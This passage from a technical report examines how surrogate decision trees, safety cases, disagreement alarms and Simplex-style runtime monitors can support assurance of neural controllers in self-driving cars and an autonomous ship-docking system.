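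Across the 13 models, accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to accuracy in predicting the car's path (a correlation of −0.1), though with so few models the true correlation could be moderately strong in either direction. Because the correlation compares models with each other, it can't show whether the reasons inside any one model affect its driving. It does show that a buyer can't judge a model's driving by how well it answers questions.

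*Drive the Thoughts* proposes checking the text against the path while the car drives. Such a monitor could detect when the text describes a move to the left but the car goes right. However, it would pass most of AutoVLA's output because it checks only whether the stated reason and the action agree.

### Letting a network see and a readable planner decide

A developer can avoid explaining the whole network by using it only for perception and prediction and leaving the decision to a planner that people can read. *A survey of decision-making and planning methods for self-driving vehicles* describes one such system, EPSILON. The system lists possible manoeuvres, uses a neural network to estimate what nearby drivers intend, simulates the outcome of each manoeuvre, and picks the one with the best balance of risk and benefit.

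Suppose, as an invented example, that a car is waiting to join a road. Its planner gives a collision a cost of 100 and waiting a cost of 5. The network estimates a 2 percent chance that an approaching driver won't give way:

- cost of going = 0.02 × 100 = 2
- cost of waiting = 5

The car goes because the network put the chance at 2 percent. If the true chance was 20 percent, the expected loss from going was 20 and the car should have waited. An engineer can find the 2 percent in the log, see that the planner applied its rule correctly, and trace the mistake to the network, but can't see why the network produced that estimate.

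The same limit applies to perception. With a readable planner, an engineer can see why the car didn't brake for a pedestrian missing from the planner's list of objects, but not why the pedestrian was missing. A proof that the planner avoids every listed object would not cover that case either.

The split also makes the tree methods usable again, because the planner's inputs are quantities such as distances and speeds. A developer could fit a surrogate to a neural planner or use a tree as the planner. The split alone doesn't make a planner readable, since Motional's planner received a list of objects and was still unreadable. But the list helped the engineers find the cyclist fault, because they could see that the cyclist was in the perception system's output and missing from the planner's input. Engineers can't make this check on a network that goes straight from images to a path, because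 it has no such list.

However, the planner can use only the information in the list. An entry such as "pedestrian, 8 metres, standing still" leaves out that the person is looking at a phone, which an end-to-end network could in principle detect from the image. Written rules can also be too rigid. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) reports that rule-based path planning often adapts poorly to the variety of real driving.

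The size of this disadvantage is much less clear. *Alpamayo-R1* reports better driving than end-to-end baselines, especially in complex encounters with other road users, but the system it describes is also a learned model that maps images to a path. The CW-Net results compare two versions of a neural planner that both work from a list of objects. Neither comparison includes a readable planner. A fair test would give an end-to-end network and a split system the same sensors, training data and routes, and let both drive long enough to compare how often they crash.

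## What can a surrogate contribute to a safety case?

The docking controller is a favourable case for using a surrogate as safety evidence because people understand its nine inputs and a tree already imitates it. The tree's value still depends on the claim it has to support.

### A safety case for the docking controller

A developer could build the safety case for the learned component with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. In each stage the developer fills in a ready-made argument pattern with claims, evidence and assumptions, and the completed patterns together form the safety case.

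For the docking controller, the top claim might be that it meets the safety requirements assigned to it, in calm water in Trondheim harbour and with an officer on the bridge. One requirement might be that the vessel touches an obstacle in fewer than one docking in 1,000. The pattern includes an explicit assumption that the assigned requirements are right, which the developer has to justify in the safety case for the whole vessel. The claims beneath the top one could look like this:

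| Claim | Main evidence | What the tree could add |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover the hazards the controller could cause | Hazard analysis, review by pilots and engineers | Examples of behaviour that no requirement covers |
| The simulator and training runs represent the harbour | Measurements of the real vessel, range of starting points | Very little |
| The developers trained and selected the network to meet the requirements | Reward terms, development log, internal tests | Clues to the cause of a fault |
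| The network meets each requirement in new situations | Independent tests, formal verification | States worth testing, but no proof |
| The network stays safe once it is on the vessel | Integration tests, monitoring, log of erroneous behaviour | An explanation for the officer, leads for an investigator |

To show with 95 percent confidence that the network meets the contact requirement, the verifiers would need about 3,000 simulated dockings from new starting points without a single contact, by the formula for failure-free testing. Gjærum and colleagues saw the network fail in some runs, so it might well not pass this test, and if it didn't, no explanation could show that it meets the requirement.

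### Where the tree helps

An engineer who reads the tree may notice something the requirements leave out. Suppose a leaf for states within 20 metres of the quay still commands forward thrust at 1.5 metres per second. The reward had no speed limit, so the requirements may not have one either. The engineer can run the network in those states and add a requirement if it also commands forward thrust. The tree's accuracy then doesn't matter, because the evidence comes from the network.

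Verifiers can also use the tree to choose tests. They might start the vessel in a state where the tree and the network disagree, or near a boundary between two leaves with very different commands. But they should use the tree only to add tests, not to drop them, because it may miss faults that the dropped tests could have caught. Hawkins and colleagues want verification to be independent of development, so verifiers would do better to fit their own tree than to use the developer's.

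After a collision, investigators could feed the logged inputs back into the network and reproduce every command. The docking tree might suggest which input to change, and they could then rerun the network to see whether the change would have prevented the collision. Ward's *Interpretability requirements* distinguishes projects that need to explain accidents afterwards from those where an accident is unacceptable and people need to predict the system's behaviour. The tree is better suited to explaining accidents than to predicting behaviour, because investigators have time to check what it suggests.

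An officer on the bridge does not have time to check an explanation and may act on a wrong one, so this use needs much stronger evidence that the tree is right.

None of these uses shows that the network meets its requirements. A proof about the tree would not show this either, unless there were also a proven limit on how far the tree's output can differ from the network's in every state.

### A worked example that failed verification

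AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning, where developers can collect a data set and check it. In reinforcement learning, the simulator produces the data as the controller acts. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore adapts AMLAS so that the data stage produces plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of data sets. The developers don't see the verification plan while they work.

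The adapted method was tried on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones. The developers tested it 1,000 times. A separate verification team then ran 500 random tests and 250 that started between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle.

| | Requirement | Developers' tests | Random verification tests | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
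| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 on any mission | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the general tests but failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the data stage and revising the plans. These failures illustrate why verifiers should look for difficult states, and a surrogate might help them find some they wouldn't think of.

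The passes are weaker evidence than they seem, though. With 1,000 tests, the 60.2 percent success rate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 60 percent. The average of 15.9 steps in unsafe zones also doesn't show that every mission stayed within 20.

The verification team also built a simplified model, although not to explain the network. They ran the vehicle 5,000 times, grouped its situations into coarse states and estimated how often each state led to the others. The program PRISM then calculated a 60.4 percent chance of reaching the goal and a 5.8 percent chance of a collision. These figures are close to the random test results, but they do not show the trouble near the obstacle.

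The printed formulas for this check contain a mistake. State 2 stands for a collision and state 3 for reaching the goal, but the formulas require a probability of at least 60 percent for state 2 and at most 10 percent for state 3. The reported results make sense, so this is probably a notation error. The mistake still shows why Hawkins and colleagues want developers to justify how they translate each requirement into mathematics, since proving the wrong formula would not show that the requirement is met, even if the controller is readable.

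It is also uncertain how much safety cases themselves help. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) reports that practitioners mostly consider them effective, but that little empirical evidence supports this view and critics say safety cases can give false assurance. A tidy tree diagram could increase that risk by making a weak argument look thorough.

### Do explanations have to be part of the evidence?

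In 2019, Jon Arne Glomsrud and colleagues at DNV argued that explanations can and must serve as evidence in assurance. They thought that current methods were aimed too narrowly at developers, and that four groups need different explanations. For the docking controller, these might be:

| Group | What they might need to know |
|---|---|
| Developers | Why the vessel hangs back from its berth |
| Assurers | Whether the controller uses its inputs sensibly in all approved conditions, and how reliable the explanation is |
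| Users, such as the officer | Whether to take over now |
| Outsiders, such as the crew of a nearby boat | Whether the vessel has noticed them and will give way |

Later work supports the division into groups. *Human-Centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Marine Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (2021) argues that explanations designed for experts don't necessarily work for passengers, other vessels or remote operators. A nearby crew would probably learn more from a light or sound signal than from a decision tree. Glomsrud and other DNV researchers returned to the assurer's perspective in *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues, 2025), which examines how testers help to build trust.

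That explanations can serve as evidence is easy to accept. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, put them into part of a safety argument for a network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient can come off a ventilator. They used three kinds:

- They looked for the training records that had most influenced a wrong prediction. Several harmful ones came from patients who had needed a breathing tube again within 48 hours, so they kept the version of the network trained without such patients.
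- They ranked the inputs by importance. Sedation level and oxygen supply came near the top, as clinicians would expect, while ethnicity, gender and age had little influence.
- They searched for small changes that would reverse a prediction. For one patient, at least five inputs had to change, which they took as a sign of robustness in that case.

The search for influential records is the most convincing of the three because it led to a change in the training data. The ranking shows that the explanation agrees with clinical knowledge, but a plausible explanation may still be wrong about the network. Jia and colleagues leave the robustness claim unfinished because one patient isn't enough to support it. They conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but can't assure safety on their own.

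One study used a network that people can't read because it separated two groups of patients better than the readable models tested. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.92, compared with 0.83 for logistic regression and 0.81 for a decision tree. A safety case can record such a choice openly, so that an assurer can judge whether the gain in performance justifies the loss of transparency.

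The claim that explanations must be part of the evidence is harder to defend. As under ISO/PAS 8800, the need for them depends on whether the safety argument relies on someone understanding the controller. For example, an argument that relies on the officer to recognise a bad manoeuvre needs evidence that the officer can do so.

### Disagreement as an alarm

Gjærum and colleagues suggested using disagreement between the tree and the network to alert a human overseer, but their results don't show what share of failures this alarm would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

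Disagreement between the tree and the network can mean the vessel has entered a state that was rare in the training records, which is a good reason for a warning. But it can also occur while the network is working normally, because the tree fits a complicated manoeuvre badly or jumps from one leaf to another.

The alarm would miss any fault that the tree had copied from the network. Both models also lack wind data, so a gust could push the vessel off course while their outputs agreed perfectly.

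Even a fairly accurate alarm could be a nuisance. Suppose the network fails in 10 of 1,000 dockings, and the alarm sounds in 90 percent of the failures and 10 percent of the successes. It would sound correctly 9 times and falsely 99 times, so only about 8 percent of alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the alarm would have to sound in only about 0.9 percent of the successes.

A typical docking takes 800 steps. If the alarm had a one-in-a-thousand chance of sounding falsely at each step, independently of the others, it would sound in 55 percent of successful dockings. The developer could set it to sound only after several disagreements in a row, but the officer would then have less time to act.

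To use the alarm as evidence, the developer would have to set its threshold on one group of runs and test it on another that includes runs with wind and sensor faults. The developer should report the share of failures the alarm caught, the number of false alarms per docking, and the time between the alarm and the point where the officer could no longer prevent a collision.

The developer should also compare the tree with simpler alarms. Hawkins and colleagues suggest checking statistically whether the inputs are close to the training data, or using the model's confidence score, if it provides one. If a check on the inputs caught the same failures, the tree would add nothing as an alarm.

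*Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships* (Murray, Rødseth and colleagues, 2022) proposes a similar plan, in which AI would work in low-risk situations and hand over to a human operator when the risk or the model's uncertainty gets too high. The paper suggests that a rule-based system is probably the best way to decide when the ship is reaching its limits, because an operator can't stay alert enough during long periods of automatic sailing.

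### A simple monitor and a backup controller

A developer can also leave the network unexplained and limit the harm it can do. The best-known design for this is the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts, which work as follows:

1. The network steers the machine.
2. A backup controller continuously computes a safe command.
3. A monitor checks whether the machine is about to break a safety limit.
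4. If it is, a switch sends the backup's command to the machine instead.

Engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the backup controller, but not the network. The US Air Force uses a system of this kind, Auto GCAS, to stop F-16 fighters from flying into the ground. The backup manoeuvre is to roll the aircraft upright and pull up. A human pilot is in control in normal flight, and the system doesn't need information about why the pilot is diving.

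A simple monitor for the docking vessel could check whether there is still room to stop. Suppose the vessel is *d* metres from the quay and heading straight for it at speed *v*. The network may keep control as long as

*d* > *vτ* + *aτ*²/2 + (*v* + *aτ*)²/2*b*

Here *a* is the strongest acceleration towards the quay that the thrusters can produce, *b* is the braking that the backup can always achieve, and *τ* is the time until the next check plus the time the backup needs to take effect. The terms *vτ* + *aτ*²/2 are the farthest the vessel could travel in that time, and the rest is its stopping distance from the highest speed it could have reached.

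With *a* and *b* both at 0.05 metres per second squared and *τ* at 2 seconds, a vessel moving at 1 metre per second has to hand over 14.2 metres from the quay, and one moving at 0.2 metres per second has to hand over at 1.4 metres. If the condition held at the last check, a handover at the next one will still be in time, whatever the network did in between. The developer could retrain the network without repeating the proof, but would have to redo the surrogate and all its fidelity tests.

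This approach has demands of its own:

- The monitor needs trustworthy measurements of distance and speed. If they come from a neural network that processes camera images, that network is now critical to safety.
- The designer has to know how hard the vessel can brake in the worst permitted wind, or with a failed thruster.
- The backup controller needs a safe state to bring the machine to. A vessel can usually stop and hold its position, but an aircraft has to keep flying.

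*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) argues that a safety architecture can make a learned component less critical but can rarely remove it completely from the safety-critical path.

Monitors also tend to intervene too early. Under the formula above, even a stationary vessel must stay at least 0.2 metres from the quay, so the designer would need another rule for coming alongside, such as allowing slow contact with the fenders. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) says that existing designs are well known to be overly conservative and can in principle still allow safety violations. It uses reinforcement learning to find a switching rule that guarantees safety and lets the untrusted controller run more of the time.

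In the traditional design, the backup stays in control permanently after a handover. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) retrain the network during operation to make it safer and let it take over again. They tried this on a ground rover in an obstacle field and on a controller for an artificial pancreas.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the backup controller with checks while the system runs, so the backup can be a neural network too. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, machines controlled by software.) In simulated groups of F-16s, the method provably prevented collisions even though the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

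A monitor provides much stronger evidence than a surrogate for the requirement that the vessel must not hit the quay. Safety engineers can already structure this argument with the safety monitor template in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise aims to limit the learned controller's authority rather than verify the whole controller.

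A surrogate would still be useful alongside the monitor. If the backup took over in 40 of 1,000 dockings, the tree might help the developer find out what those dockings had in common.

### The surrogate needs evidence too

A surrogate that supports a claim or advises an officer is more software that can fail. Conventional methods can check a tree's code because it consists of fixed tests and formulas. The developer also has to show that the tree describes the network accurately enough, which is harder. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) warns that concrete methods for proving an explanation correct are still lacking.

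The tree also has to match the version of the network on board. Jia and colleagues say that developers should generate new explanations whenever they update the model. A tree for the previous version could run without any error message while explaining a controller the robot no longer uses.

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, offer a structure for this part of the safety case. The developer argues that the explanation uses the right method, reaches the right people at the right time and place, and has a format they can understand. Applied to the seafarer's docking display, the argument has obvious gaps:

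| What the developer must show | Evidence for the docking display |
|---|---|
| The method gives the right kind of explanation and is faithful enough | Average errors, but no test of whether the tree uses the same inputs as the network |
| The officer gets the explanation when and where it is useful | A design for the display, but no trial on a bridge |
| The officer understands the format | No test with seafarers |

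Ward and Habli warn that even explanations with high fidelity can mislead. On a ship, the most dangerous error might be false reassurance. Suppose a small boat drifts towards the docking vessel, and the display shows a long bar for obstacles. The officer concludes that the controller has detected the boat, and waits. But the bar is long only because the tree has attributed the nearby berth's effect to the obstacle, and the network is about to continue ahead. The officer might have taken over sooner without the display.

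Murray and colleagues warn that poorly designed explanations could make matters worse by giving operators more information that they don't understand. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* reports that transparency has shown promising effects on human performance in other fields, but that little is known about its effects at sea.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest letting experts evaluate explanations during verification. In their example, clinicians could examine an eye-disease system's map of the retina without seeing its diagnosis. A similar trial could show officers the docking display in simulated approaches, some with deliberately wrong explanations, and measure whether the officers took over at the right moments. Comparing them with a group that had no display would show whether it helped.

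DNV's modular approach could set out who is responsible for the surrogate. *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* (Hafver, 2025), a presentation of DNV's practice for AI-enabled systems, describes "assurance contracts" that keep the modules of a safety argument consistent. For example, the supplier of the docking tree might guarantee the tree's maximum error for one version of the network in a stated set of conditions. If the network changed, the guarantee and any claim that relied on it would lapse.

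None of the worked examples from York is a precedent for using a surrogate to justify approving a system. Jia and colleagues' network had not been used on patients, and they say it might need clinical trials first. Imrie and colleagues' vehicle existed only in simulation and failed verification. Ward and Habli's example, the same eye-disease system, uses no surrogate. One network maps the retina and another makes a diagnosis from that map, so clinicians can follow the overall process even though nobody has interpreted either network.
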